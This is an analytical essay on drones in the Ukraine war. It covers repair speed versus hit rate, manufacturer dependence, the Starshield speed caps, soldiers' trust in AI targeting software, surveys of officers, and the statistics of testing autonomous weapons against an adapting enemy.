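share of time working = enemy's response time ÷ (enemy's response time + time to fix)

| Time to fix the drone | Enemy responds in 30 days | Enemy responds in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days (unit's own workshop) | 91% | 97% |
| 7 days (weekly software update) | 81% | 93% |
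| 60 days (change at the factory) | 33% | 60% |
| 270 days (redesign) | 10% | 25% |

If the enemy counters a drone after 30 days, and the drone then hits nothing until it is fixed, a plain drone that hits 30 percent of the time and takes three days to fix averages 27 percent over the whole cycle. A better drone that hits 60 percent of the time but needs 60 days for a factory fix averages only 20 percent. If the enemy needs 90 days, the better drone averages 36 percent and the plain one 29 percent. This model exaggerates the effect, because a countermeasure seldom works everywhere at once and engineers can start on the next fix before they need it. But it explains how soldiers can reasonably prefer a drone that did worse in a demonstration.

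New radios help against electronic warfare, but the Azov officer estimated that this made up only about 10 percent of Russia's effort against drones. The rest included nets, observation posts, interceptor drones and hundreds of people with shotguns. A unit has to counter these mostly by changing its routes and tactics, which it can do with any drone whose flight it controls.

### What a workshop can change

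A plain FPV drone is a frame with motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a small flight computer. Many of these parts are interchangeable between models, so a technician can take a motor from one damaged drone and a camera from another and build a working third. Faults are fairly easy to find. If the video cuts out, the technician can swap the transmitter and see whether the picture returns. Jajcay's team could salvage some of its faulty drones.

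The Azov officer's main advice to the United States was that "drones in their basic configuration, right out of the box" don't give the best results, and that every unit should have its own drone laboratory. The officer said American forces mostly hand drones to units without thinking about how those units will reconfigure them. However, the officer also said that an American unit with standard Hornets would have good drones for short-range work. They wouldn't stay good for long without someone to modify them.

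The Hornet is the officer's best example. The basic version flies up to 50 kilometers. Ukrainian units changed the propulsion and added satellite communications, among other modifications, and by the time of the interview their version could reach 250 kilometers. The first tests took place in early winter, and the modified drones went into combat about a month later, in January or February 2026. The campaign against Russian supply routes depended on the units' modifications.

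The Hornet can recognize and attack targets by itself, so this is also evidence that front-line workshops can work on an autonomous drone. But the changes the officer was willing to describe were to the engine and the communications, which technicians can test piece by piece. The officer didn't mention any unit retraining the recognition software.

Laboratories also have drawbacks. They need technicians, whom an army short of infantry may want elsewhere, and a corps can spare them more easily than a small battalion can. If every unit modifies its drones differently, one unit's spare parts and instructions may be useless to its neighbor. A bad modification can also ruin a working drone.

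### When the fault is in the software

Recognition software can fail without any visible fault in the drone. If it steers the drone into a bush beside a truck, the crew can see the result, but the cause might be shade, a dirty lens, a poor camera or a lack of similar trucks in the training pictures. A neural network stores what it has learned in millions of numbers, and no single number is the faulty part.

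To correct the mistake, someone has to collect pictures of similar cases, label them, retrain the network and check that the new version hasn't become worse at recognizing other targets. A crew usually has neither the training data nor the time. Even with both, it couldn't retrain closed software, which only the maker can inspect and change. The crew can clean the lens, avoid the conditions in which the software fails, or turn the function off and fly by hand, but it depends on the maker for anything else.

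The enemy may be able to confuse targeting software just by repainting its vehicles. Photographs that appeared in the spring of 2026 show Russian military trucks with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls over their green paint, which TWZ describes as an attempt to confuse Ukraine's AI-assisted drones. The Azov officer said that no Russian countermeasure was yet effective, and nobody has shown that the paint worked. If it did, drones hunting without an operator would keep missing such trucks until somebody retrained the software, while an operator watching the video would still see a truck and could target it the same day.

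### American and German drones in Ukraine

Western companies have had mixed results with drones designed far from the front. In April 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that small drones from American startups had performed poorly in Ukraine. According to the Kyiv Independent's summary of the report, *WSJ*, people who knew the drones called them expensive, glitchy and hard to repair, and Russian electronic warfare made them fly off course. AeroVironment objected to the inclusion of its Switchblade. In *Switchblade's Success in Ukraine*, Nawabi (2024) replied for the company that thousands of its drones were in Ukraine and were completing their missions under intense electronic warfare. Nawabi gave no hit rate, so the reply doesn't settle how well the drones perform.

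The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025) described setbacks at Anduril, an American company that builds drones and military software. According to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, the newspaper reported that Ukraine's security service had stopped using the company's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they lost communication and missed their targets. Anduril responded that its drones had hit a significant number of Russian targets.

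Anduril has conceded part of the criticism. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said that Altius and Ghost, a small uncrewed helicopter, struggled early in the war, when electronic warfare cut many drones' hit rates to only 10 to 15 percent. Anduril delivered about 100 Altius drones in 2023 under a $40 million contract, or roughly $400,000 each if the contract covered nothing else. If Altius hit targets at the same rate as those other drones, each hit cost between $2.7 million and $4 million.

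Ghost shows how long a redesign can take. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flights. A spokesperson replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming, and that the updated Ghost X, which reached the front in December 2023, addressed the lessons from earlier that year. Less than a year is quick for a new version of an aircraft, but by the Azov officer's estimate, electronic warfare conditions could have changed several times in the meantime.

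Software faults can take much less time to fix when the manufacturer's engineers are present. During one Altius trial, Anduril found a software fault that made the launch tube recoil dangerously, and the drone flew successfully two days later. The company says it has kept engineers with Ukrainian units almost continuously, at its own expense, to observe the drones and send out updates. This is a sensible answer to the Azov officer's complaint, but it leaves the unit reliant on the manufacturer, and a company can hardly station engineers with every brigade on a long front.

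Reports on the German company Helsing are more detailed and more disputed. In 2024 it agreed to supply Ukraine with 4,000 HF-1 attack drones, which it built with a Ukrainian partner, and it later began replacing them with its own HX-2. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on a German defense ministry presentation from the previous November. According to Kyiv Post, about 40 percent of the HF-1s delivered were still in storage, and only a quarter of the HX-2s launched successfully in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. The presentation also said that both models lacked intended AI components, including terminal guidance. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) adds that three of Bloomberg's sources said jamming cut the drones' links with their operators.

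Helsing denied that the HX-2 often failed at takeoff. It told The Defense Post that Bloomberg's main source, a presentation, was "unapproved and unverified" and that Ukraine had ordered more than 1,000 of the drones. The German ministry confirmed that its management hadn't reviewed or approved the presentation. This makes the presentation weaker evidence of the ministry's official judgment, but its figures could still be correct.

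A Ukrainian document recorded five hits in 14 cases for the HX-2 drone, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*, which summarizes a report in the German newspaper *Die Welt*. With so few cases, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 61 percent. The document listed unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls as the problems, and three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the failed launches on the catapult. A front-line workshop might be able to repair a catapult, but it couldn't reprogram the touch controls or supply missing AI components.

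The German broadcaster DW saw some of these problems near Pokrovsk, as it reported in *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (July 2026). On the first attempt, the HX-2's motor failed to start because of trouble connecting to the ground station. On the second, the drone took off, but clouds made navigation difficult and the crew aborted the flight. On its next deployment, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. Its commander said the soldiers had found several shortcomings and had a support chat with the manufacturer, whose representatives would soon come to look into them.

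The same article gives the best evidence that a maker can fix a disappointing drone. Oleksandr Karpyuk, the unit's senior sergeant, said that the HF-1 did poorly at first, but that Helsing responded to feedback and the drone then hit more than 50 percent of its targets in the Pokrovsk area. Karpyuk seems to be the same man who publicly criticized the HF-1's price a year earlier, which makes his praise somewhat more credible.

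None of these cases isolates the effect of autonomy. Some of the drones had trouble because they still depended on a link to an operator, and simple Ukrainian drones also failed in large numbers. The Western drones more clearly shared a high price and a dependence on the manufacturer for repairs and changes.

### Autonomy as a separate part

Autonomous software doesn't have to come in a sealed aircraft. The HF-1 was a plywood drone with Helsing's Altra software installed. Helsing's Ukrainian partner also advertised it without the software, for up to €1,800. According to Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones*, which reports Bloomberg's findings from April 2025, Karpyuk put the full price at €16,700. If both figures are right, Helsing's contribution accounted for almost 90 percent of the full price. Helsing said the drone cost less than Karpyuk claimed.

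Some Ukrainian soldiers said the software was less effective than the software on much cheaper drones. But Maksym Sheremet, the founder of the Kyiv drone laboratory Dronarnia, told Bloomberg that despite some problems it was working really well, at up to 75 kilometers. Helsing updated it every week to correct errors found in use. In the model above, a drone that is fixed weekly works 81 percent of the time even if the enemy responds within a month, not much less than one that a unit can fix in its own workshop.

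Cheap vision modules, such as the $70 one from The Fourth Law, further separate the recognition software from the rest of the drone. The module sits between the camera and the flight computer of an ordinary FPV drone. In principle, a frontline unit can change the radio, battery or motors without touching the recognition software, and if the module fails, the crew can disconnect it and fly by hand. Where the maker can update modules remotely, one correction can reach hundreds of units at once, whereas a better antenna from one brigade's workshop helps other brigades only after they hear about it and build their own.

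The maker still has to learn what went wrong, which is hard because the module's own recording is normally destroyed with the drone. The pilot may have saved the video, but it ends when the link is lost, and the software matters most after that. A second drone filming from above can show that the attack missed, but not what the module's camera saw just before. Fiber-optic drones would provide much better recordings, but their pilots have less need of the module.

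### The Starshield restrictions

Drones that fly too far for an ordinary radio link often use satellites instead, and a workshop can't repair a satellite service that someone else has restricted. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones began to lose their Starshield connection when they flew faster than about 160 kilometers per hour. The cap lasted ten days, according to *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026). It returned in November, nearly three weeks after it had ended.

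In the November 12 article *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* (Ravid, 2026), an unnamed Ukrainian official describes limitations of 10 percent on the first day and 50 percent on the second, and says that on the third "100% of the missions fail". That can hardly include every drone using the satellite system, because a Ukrainian diplomat told the same reporter that the service shut down only above 100 miles per hour, and crews could fly more slowly. The claim may well be true of interceptor drones sent after Russia's jet-powered attack drones, some of which can reach 600 kilometers per hour.

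Nobody has publicly explained who imposed the cap. SpaceX responded, "There has been no change" (Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). Elon Musk, who runs the company, had said in October that the use of Starshield was up to the US government. The government had not commented publicly by mid-November (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*). Two Ukrainian soldiers told Cook that the limits were still in place. One of them said the limits slowed the work and wasted valuable time, which suggests that some missions continued.

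The damage was still serious at the end of the month. In *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026), two Ukrainian military sources described very heavy losses of mid-range strike drones on some missions and the cancellation of others. One source said the speed cap applied only over occupied Ukrainian territory, whereas Zelensky had earlier reported disruptions along the entire front line as well. The affected area may have shrunk, or the accounts may disagree.

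A lower speed could explain some of the losses. According to Cook, the cap cut the speed of some widely used drones by half. A drone that covered 200 kilometers in about 38 minutes would then need 75, so Russian air defenses would have twice as long to shoot it down. Ordinary FPV drones don't have this problem, because their radio or cable links don't pass through an American company.

Helsing has benefited from the dispute, at least by the industry's own account. In October an unnamed defense industry source said that demand for the HX-2 was growing because it doesn't need Starlink, and that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in a year (Rozouvan, 2026, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*). Yet Helsing had told DW for its July article that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. Most of the missions may have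 come later, but the trade publication Defense Express cautioned that the claims were hard to verify independently, according to 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (2026). The Russians can also still try to jam the HX-2's radio link to its operator.

A drone that chose its own targets could operate without either link. The First Corps Azov already has such drones, but its policy requires an operator to make the final decision to strike. At 250 kilometers, that requires a long-distance connection. The corps has communication systems besides Starlink, but the officer would not describe them. If Starlink and those systems all failed, the corps would have to attack closer targets or let the software decide.

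## What makes crews and commanders trust a drone

Soldiers can mean three different things when they say they trust a drone. They may expect it to hit the target, they may expect it not to hit their own side or civilians, or they may be willing to answer for the result if something goes wrong. The First Corps Azov's insistence on an operator's approval therefore doesn't necessarily show distrust of the software.

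A drone can earn one of these without the others. In the earlier supply-road example, the software found most of the military trucks, but about one attack in eight would have hit a civilian vehicle. A crew could reasonably expect that drone to hit something and still refuse to launch it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) warns that American officers may accept AI weapons they don't trust. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) also treats operational failure and accountability as separate problems for trust in autonomous weapons.

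Crews learn about a drone's aim much faster than about its rare mistakes. A few dozen flights give a fair idea of the hit rate. But if the software attacked friendly troops once in every 500 flights, a crew that flew the drone 100 times would have only an 18 percent chance of seeing it happen. Crews therefore have to judge this risk from other people's evidence, such as the maker's tests or the legal review an army conducts before adopting a weapon.

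Even if autonomous drones rarely made mistakes, it would still be unclear who was responsible for a bad strike. A pilot who hits the wrong truck can at least explain what the video showed. If software chose the truck, the blame could fall on the soldier who launched the drone, the officer who set the search area or the company that trained the network. A cautious officer may prefer a less accurate drone with a pilot because everyone knows who made the decision.

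### Relying on software too much or too little

Psychologists studied trust in automation in cockpits and control rooms long before cheap drones carried neural networks. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called excessive reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". John Lee and Katrina See argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that designers should aim for calibration, meaning trust that matches what a system can do, rather than as much trust as possible.

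How much a crew should trust guidance software depends on the conditions of each flight. Suppose an expert with a clear fiber-optic picture hits 80 percent of targets by hand and 70 percent with the software, while a radio pilot under jamming hits 20 percent by hand and 60 percent with it. The expert should fly by hand, and the radio pilot should use the software. A brigade that banned the software would lose 40 hits in every 100 jammed flights, and one that required it would lose 10 in every 100 fiber-optic flights.

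The caution of Ukrainian crews in early 2025 seems to have been mostly an accurate reading of how the drones performed rather than a bias. The Fourth Law later said it had worked on the weakness that the Typhoon unit had complained about. But a judgment that was accurate in early 2025 may be badly out of date by the end of 2026.

Crews can also give up on a module too early. If a module works on 60 percent of flights, two trials in a row will both fail 16 percent of the time. A crew that stores the module after those two failures gets no further evidence, so it won't notice when a software update fixes the problem. Crews that rely too much on a drone's aim tend to correct this sooner, because they see the misses. But they can't correct for mistakes nobody sees, such as an attack on a civilian car after the video has cut out.

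Lushenko (2026) notes in *AI, trust, and the war room* that service members can be so skeptical of AI that they intervene constantly and lose its benefits. A pilot who takes back control every time a guided drone wobbles may fly worse than one who relies on the guidance or one who never switches it on.

Good displays can help pilots judge when to hand control to the software. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by The Fourth Law in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot steered the drone toward an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, selected it, and saw a red flash confirming that the software had locked on. The pilot then released the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. In combat, the software takes over for up to the last 500 meters. The flash doesn't show whether the software will keep tracking a car that drives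 under trees, so the pilot still has to judge that.

### What commanders, makers and pilots say

Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI "is in use virtually everywhere" but that "it can make mistakes", according to the Kyiv Independent. He also said that virtually all of Ukraine's technological weapons had elements of AI. A commander-in-chief has reasons to make his army sound both modern and careful. His description is also broad enough to include image stabilizers, so it is hard to tell from it what he would let a drone do alone.

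Andriy Chulyk co-founded Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules and software for drones. "We're not going along the route of that full autonomy," he told the Kyiv Independent in 2025. He pointed out that Tesla had worked on self-driving cars for ten years with enormous resources and still hadn't made a product that people could be sure of.

The comparison with self-driving cars is unfair to drones in one respect. A car has to avoid a serious accident on practically every trip, but a drone could be a useful weapon even if it failed often, and armies already accept FPV drones that miss most of the time. The comparison is much better for the risk of hitting the wrong people, because armies need those errors to be very rare, just as carmakers need accidents to be. Self-driving has also done better than Chulyk's example suggests. Waymo was already carrying passengers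 without a driver in several American cities in 2025, though its cars use expensive sensors and detailed maps of streets that are not under fire.

Chulyk's company sells products that assist a pilot, so it loses nothing if customers decide that full autonomy is a long way off. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law has the opposite interest. In October 2026 he told NPR that AI gives an army an asymmetric advantage over an enemy with far greater capabilities, and that it "can make you 10,000 times more effective". He can't have been referring to the hit rate, because if a drone hits its target 20 percent of the time, its replacement can do at most five times better. Azhnyuk may have meant that one person could launch many drones, but even then the number is promotional and not based on measurement.

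Azhnyuk's less flattering statements deserve more weight, because a seller gains little by telling customers that the most ambitious version of the product isn't ready. In 2025 the executive told the Kyiv Independent that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already feasible but that mass deployment was a whole different challenge. In 2026 the head of the company's test team, who uses the call sign Stab, still stressed that humans select the targets. The analyst Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in drones, because AI "sounds really cool and sexy".

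Some people who use the technology sound just as enthusiastic. Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* ("Found it, hit it. Without an operator now", October 2026) quotes a speaker, apparently a drone operator, who calls the technology "super". The speaker says the AI spots a target from a kilometer away and already has a box around it when the operator may not even see it.

This is a big change from the complaints of early 2025. On the basic camera described earlier, a tank a kilometer away would be only about two pixels long, so the speaker must be describing a better camera, a narrower view or both. But the praise is for software that finds and marks objects, and a person can admire that and still want to check what it has marked before the drone strikes. We also can't tell from one delighted user how often the software marks the wrong thing, such as a shed.

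Expert pilots who say that a skilled human does as well as guidance software are defending a skill that took them months to acquire. They may still be right, and few people are better placed to judge. But novices, who stand to gain the most from the software, seldom give interviews about it.

In August 2026, Ukraine's defense ministry described machine vision and AI on every front-line drone as its strategic goal, according to ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026). More than 200 Ukrainian companies were working on drones that use AI. The following month, InternetUA's *ШІ змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report in which Ukraine said that strikes using AI had increased tenfold during the year. Without the starting number, it is unclear whether such strikes are still a small minority, and "using AI" could mean anything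 from terminal guidance to choosing the target.

The ministry follows a principle known as "human in the loop", under which software may find and identify a target but a person always makes the final decision to strike, according to InternetUA's *До 90% швидше* (2026). The ministry's AI center, A1, which opened in March 2026, takes the same approach. The headline of LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026) gives the center's view that the question isn't how to reach 100 percent autonomy.

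How strict this principle is depends on what counts as the final decision. In the *Financial Times* account, the operator sets parameters before launch, and the system then helps to detect and classify targets from dozens of categories. The principle limits autonomy if a person must approve each target, but a drone that selects its own targets could satisfy it if setting the parameters is enough. An officer who approves an area and a list of target types takes responsibility for strikes on vehicles that no one on the officer's side has seen.

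### Surveys of soldiers who direct airstrikes

The best-known survey on soldiers' trust in drones asked only about aircraft flown by people. Between 2014 and early 2015, political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 US troops who direct airstrikes from the ground or help to observe targets. They asked whether the troops preferred support from a crewed aircraft or from a large drone such as the Predator, which a crew flies remotely from a base far away. The research was published in 2019 as *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*.

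In one survey, almost 90 percent of respondents preferred crewed aircraft to remotely piloted ones when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high, according to an earlier article quoted in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) puts the figure at 63 percent for scenarios with a high risk to both the aircrew and the ground troops. In interviews, air controllers said they would rather have one crewed A-10 attack plane than ten remotely piloted aircraft.

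In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. They note that they did not test whether the troops' perceptions were correct. Their critics tried to test this, and argued that the record of strikes contradicts the troops' answers.

Anderson and colleagues, who include senior drone pilots, report that over 70 percent of Reaper drone strikes in the Libyan city of Sirte were so close to friendly troops that the ground commander had to accept the risk. Some landed within 25 meters of them. In Manbij in Syria, Predators and Reapers carried out about 40 percent of the coalition's air strikes. Ground troops would probably not have kept asking for these strikes if they thought the drones would kill them.

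But some of the team's other figures are compatible with a preference for crewed aircraft. Drones flew a third of the US Air Force's sorties in the region but made only 7 percent of the strikes in 2015 and 9 percent in 2016. They took part in over 80 percent of attacks, usually by finding the enemy and passing the target to another aircraft. The team attributes the drones' low share of strikes to fighters' larger bombs and higher speed. This is plausible, but the figures would be similar if troops trusted drones to find targets and preferred crewed aircraft to strike them.

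Askonas and Howard, one of whom had directed airstrikes in Iraq, checked the fear of friendly fire against the historical record. They found one documented case in Iraq and Afghanistan of a drone killing or injuring American troops by mistake, compared with dozens for crewed aircraft. But crewed aircraft also made far more strikes. If their share of strikes had always been what it was in 2015, they would be expected to cause about 13 incidents for every drone incident even if both were equally safe. The drones' record is still slightly better than that, but one case is too few to measure a rate, and drones probably made an even smaller share of strikes before 2015.

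The critics expected the distrust to fade with familiarity, and *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from the American think tank CNAS, predicted in its subtitle that troops would learn to trust drones. The survey offers only weak support for this. On average, respondents had worked with drones in 20 percent of the strikes they directed. Those with more drone experience than average were slightly more favorable to drones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The respondents also weren't a random sample, and those with the most drone experience were in special operations units that the survey didn't identify.

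Later events fit the prediction better. In 2014 American troops distrusted remote piloting, which was then the new technology. A decade later, Ukrainian soldiers considered it dependable and doubted the software that might replace it. Soldiers' answers about a technology in its early years can therefore be a poor guide to what armies will use ten years later. Autonomy may not follow the same path, though, because a remote pilot is still a person who can be asked, warned and blamed.

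### Surveys about autonomous weapons

Lushenko's 2026 article covers autonomy. It draws on an October 2023 survey by Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the United States draws its generals and admirals. *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's earlier Modern War Institute article on the same survey, reports that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers.

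Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI technology that the US Army uses in a large war against an equal opponent. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including the mission, the precision, the degree of autonomy and the number of civilians killed. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one changed the officers' trust. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

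| Feature of the imaginary technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Full autonomy reduced the officers' average trust by a modest 0.09 compared with shared control, leaving it above the neutral midpoint of 0.5. The officers also trusted fully manual systems less than those with shared control, so they didn't simply want as much human involvement as possible. Their preference for shared control fits terminal guidance fairly well, since a pilot chooses the target and software steers the drone on its final approach.

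Going from the lowest number of civilian deaths to the highest reduced trust by 0.31, over three times the effect of full autonomy. Going from the lowest precision to the highest raised trust by 0.11, enough on average to make up for the loss of human control. But combining strikes with full autonomy lowered trust by 0.12. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable".

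The survey told officers how precise each system was, whereas a crew in Ukraine has to learn this from a maker's brochure, a neighboring unit or its own misses. The results therefore show what officers would want if they knew how well a weapon performed, but much of the real dispute is about how well these weapons perform.

The article presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. Lushenko's earlier article presented the same answers as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield. The earlier interpretation better fits the scenario, which has army forces adopting a new technology in the middle of a war. Neither interpretation closely matches the decision of an FPV crew choosing between two kinds of drone to attack one target.

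In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 American officer cadets. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed a lot to the mission. Although cadets have no experience of answering for a misdirected strike, the results suggest that young soldiers may be more easily persuaded to trust AI.

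Surveys taken outside combat are much better at comparing reasons than at predicting use. They can show, for instance, that civilian deaths matter more to officers than autonomy does. But Lushenko concedes that the survey didn't reproduce the stress, anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. An exhausted crew might accept whatever the software suggests or refuse anything unfamiliar. The officers also had nothing to lose by saying they distrusted a weapon, whereas a unit that has run out of pilots misses targets if it is too cautious to use one.

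### Points for strikes on video

Ukraine gives its drone units a material reason to keep a camera on the target. Units upload video of their strikes, officials check the footage and award points, and the units spend the points on drones and other equipment in a state marketplace. In mid-2025 a unit earned 6 points for killing a Russian soldier and 40 for destroying a tank. Later that year the government doubled the reward for killing a soldier, and it adjusts the values as its priorities change.

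In 2025, the value of a strike depended on its target, so a unit could earn as much for a strike with guidance software as for one that a pilot steered by hand. The government may have added a bonus or penalty for autonomous strikes since then. But even when both kinds of strike have the same value, the need for video can favor piloted drones, because a unit earns nothing for a hit it can't prove.

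Suppose a unit launches 100 piloted drones near the front. They hit 30 targets, and the unit's reconnaissance drone films 27 of the hits. The unit then sends 100 autonomous drones much farther, where no second drone can follow. They hit 50 similar targets, but the unit gets usable footage of only 20. The autonomous drones do more damage but earn fewer points. They would earn more points only if the unit could film more than 27 of the 50 hits.

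Near the front, however, a crew that cares only about points may well want terminal guidance software, because the reconnaissance drone's footage doesn't depend on the FPV drone's link. If the software raises the number of hits from 30 to 50 and the reconnaissance drone films nine out of ten, the number of hits that earn points rises from 27 to 45.

A live picture is useful even without a points scheme. A pilot can turn away when a civilian car drives into view, and a commander can see at once whether to send another drone. Afterward, the recording shows what the pilot could see when deciding to attack, which matters to anyone who has to answer for the strike. An autonomous drone that flies without a link usually leaves no such record.

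Sales on the marketplace could also show how much crews trust autonomy. In August 2026 the marketplace offered 46 products with AI, according to ForUA, including modules that recognize targets and modules that steer the final approach. Comparing sales of those products with sales of plain drones to the same units would give better evidence of trust than officers' ratings on a five-point scale.

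## Testing an autonomous weapon against an enemy who adapts

A crew sees too few flights to judge how often a drone attacks the wrong people, so it relies on tests that others have run. Engineers use the word "verification" for producing such evidence, both before and during use. To verify a piloted drone, testers only have to show that it takes off, obeys commands, sends back a usable picture, and explodes at the right time. They don't have to show that it can tell an army truck from a school bus, because the pilot looks at the target before hitting it.

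The pilot of a remotely piloted drone might notice in the last few seconds that a child is standing beside the target truck, or that a soldier has raised both hands. When software chooses the target, no person looks at it before the strike, so testers have to think of such situations months ahead and show that the software handles them acceptably.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an army will accept at most one wrongful attack in 1,000, counting attacks on civilians, on its own troops and on soldiers who have surrendered. Testers fly the drone n times and see no wrongful attack. If every flight has the same probability p of one, and the flights are independent, then

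chance of n clean flights = (1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small failure rates the solution is simple:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

A weapon that completes 30 test flights without a failure could still have a failure rate of almost 10 percent, though that record might satisfy many crews. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flights without a failure, and each wrongful attack during the test raises the number of flights needed.

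| Wrongful attacks during the test | Flights needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,800 |

Common faults show up much sooner. In the earlier supply-road example, one attack in eight would hit a civilian vehicle, and two dozen attacks would almost certainly reveal that. But the test for rare faults also often fails weapons that meet the standard. A drone that attacks wrongly once in 2,000 flights, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 flights without a failure.

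Keeping a person in the decision makes testing far easier. If the software proposes a wrong target one time in 50 and the pilot rejects 95 percent of the wrong ones, the rate of wrongful attacks falls to one in 1,000. Testers then need about 150 trials of the software without an error, plus a separate check that pilots catch its mistakes.

A country that buys millions of drones a year can manage even 3,000 test flights. Test drones need no explosive, so they can land and fly again. Ten crews each making 20 flights a day would finish in 15 days, and software can work through recorded video even faster. Making the trials independent and similar to real use is much harder.

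A flight counts toward the 3,000 only if a wrongful attack was possible on it. A flight over an empty field gives no evidence about how the drone treats civilians. Repeating the same test also adds little. If testers fly 100 times past each of 30 vehicles, and the software reacts to a given vehicle the same way every time, they have in effect run 30 trials, and the bound is back at almost 10 percent.

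An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. Four seasons, three kinds of light, four kinds of terrain and three kinds of camouflage make 144 combinations. If testers spread 3,000 flights evenly over them, each combination gets about 21. Even if none of those 21 flights fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for that combination is still 13 percent. A drone that is very safe overall might therefore still attack the wrong thing one time in eight at dusk, in snow, among trees.

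### Why a good result expires

The bound applies only to the software version tested and the conditions of the test. Suppose a drone completes its 3,000 test flights in summer without a wrongful attack. By January, one attack in five takes place over snow, where 5 percent of the software's attacks are wrongful. Even if the rate stays at one in 1,000 everywhere else, the overall rate is now about 11 in 1,000, although the drone is unchanged and the summer result was correct when the testers signed it.

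Engineers can retrain the software on winter pictures, but the retrained network is not the one they tested. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* listed modifying and training models for new or complex environments among the jobs that people still had to do for drones with machine learning. Helsing was updating its drone software weekly that year. At that pace, crews would always have replaced the tested version before a 15-day test ended.

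Developers can reduce the work of testing by automatically rerunning old trials after every update, a method called regression testing. It is good at catching updates that make the software worse at handling familiar conditions. But it can't cover conditions missing from the old trials, and developers who keep correcting the software against the same pictures will eventually fit it too closely to those pictures.

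Software that keeps learning during use is even harder to test, because it may change after every flight. Lundgren and Wood argue that such weapons almost certainly can't go through the testing an army needs before fielding them. This is one reason to freeze a network before a mission, even though it then can't adapt to the enemy.

An enemy, unlike snow, looks for the software's weak points. If drones meet 1,000 kinds of scene equally often in a test, and the software always fails in one of them and never in the others, its average failure rate is one in 1,000. But if the enemy discovers that scene and stages it in a third of the places the drones search, the rate rises to about one in three. The average depends on how often each scene occurs, which the enemy can influence.

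The enemy may also adapt without knowing anything about the weapon's software. If soldiers start driving civilian cars because army trucks attract drones, the side using the drones must either let those cars pass or accept more attacks on civilians. A test against marked army trucks would give it little idea of how many civilians the drones would hit if they were allowed to attack civilian cars.

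Testers can imitate an enemy by setting up a red team, a group whose job is to make the weapon fail. This is probably the most useful kind of test for finding faults, but it doesn't yield an upper limit on the failure rate, such as 3/n, because the team doesn't pick its scenes at random. If the team finds no weakness in two weeks, a more inventive opponent with two months may still find one. The real enemy can also capture a drone that failed to explode and study its software at leisure.

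### What the rules demand

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to work as expected against "adaptive adversaries" that take practicable countermeasures, and to stay within the time and area their commander intended. It calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software and for realistic tests. Developers must test a weapon again after changes to its software. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

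The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might exercise by deciding where and when to launch. It doesn't require a person to approve each target, although people often describe it that way. It sets no maximum failure rate, so officials have to decide whether 300 trials without a failure are enough or 3,000. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but not the legal review. Lundgren and Wood still quote the 2023 text as the American definition in a November 2026 draft, which suggests that at least this part of the directive remains in force.

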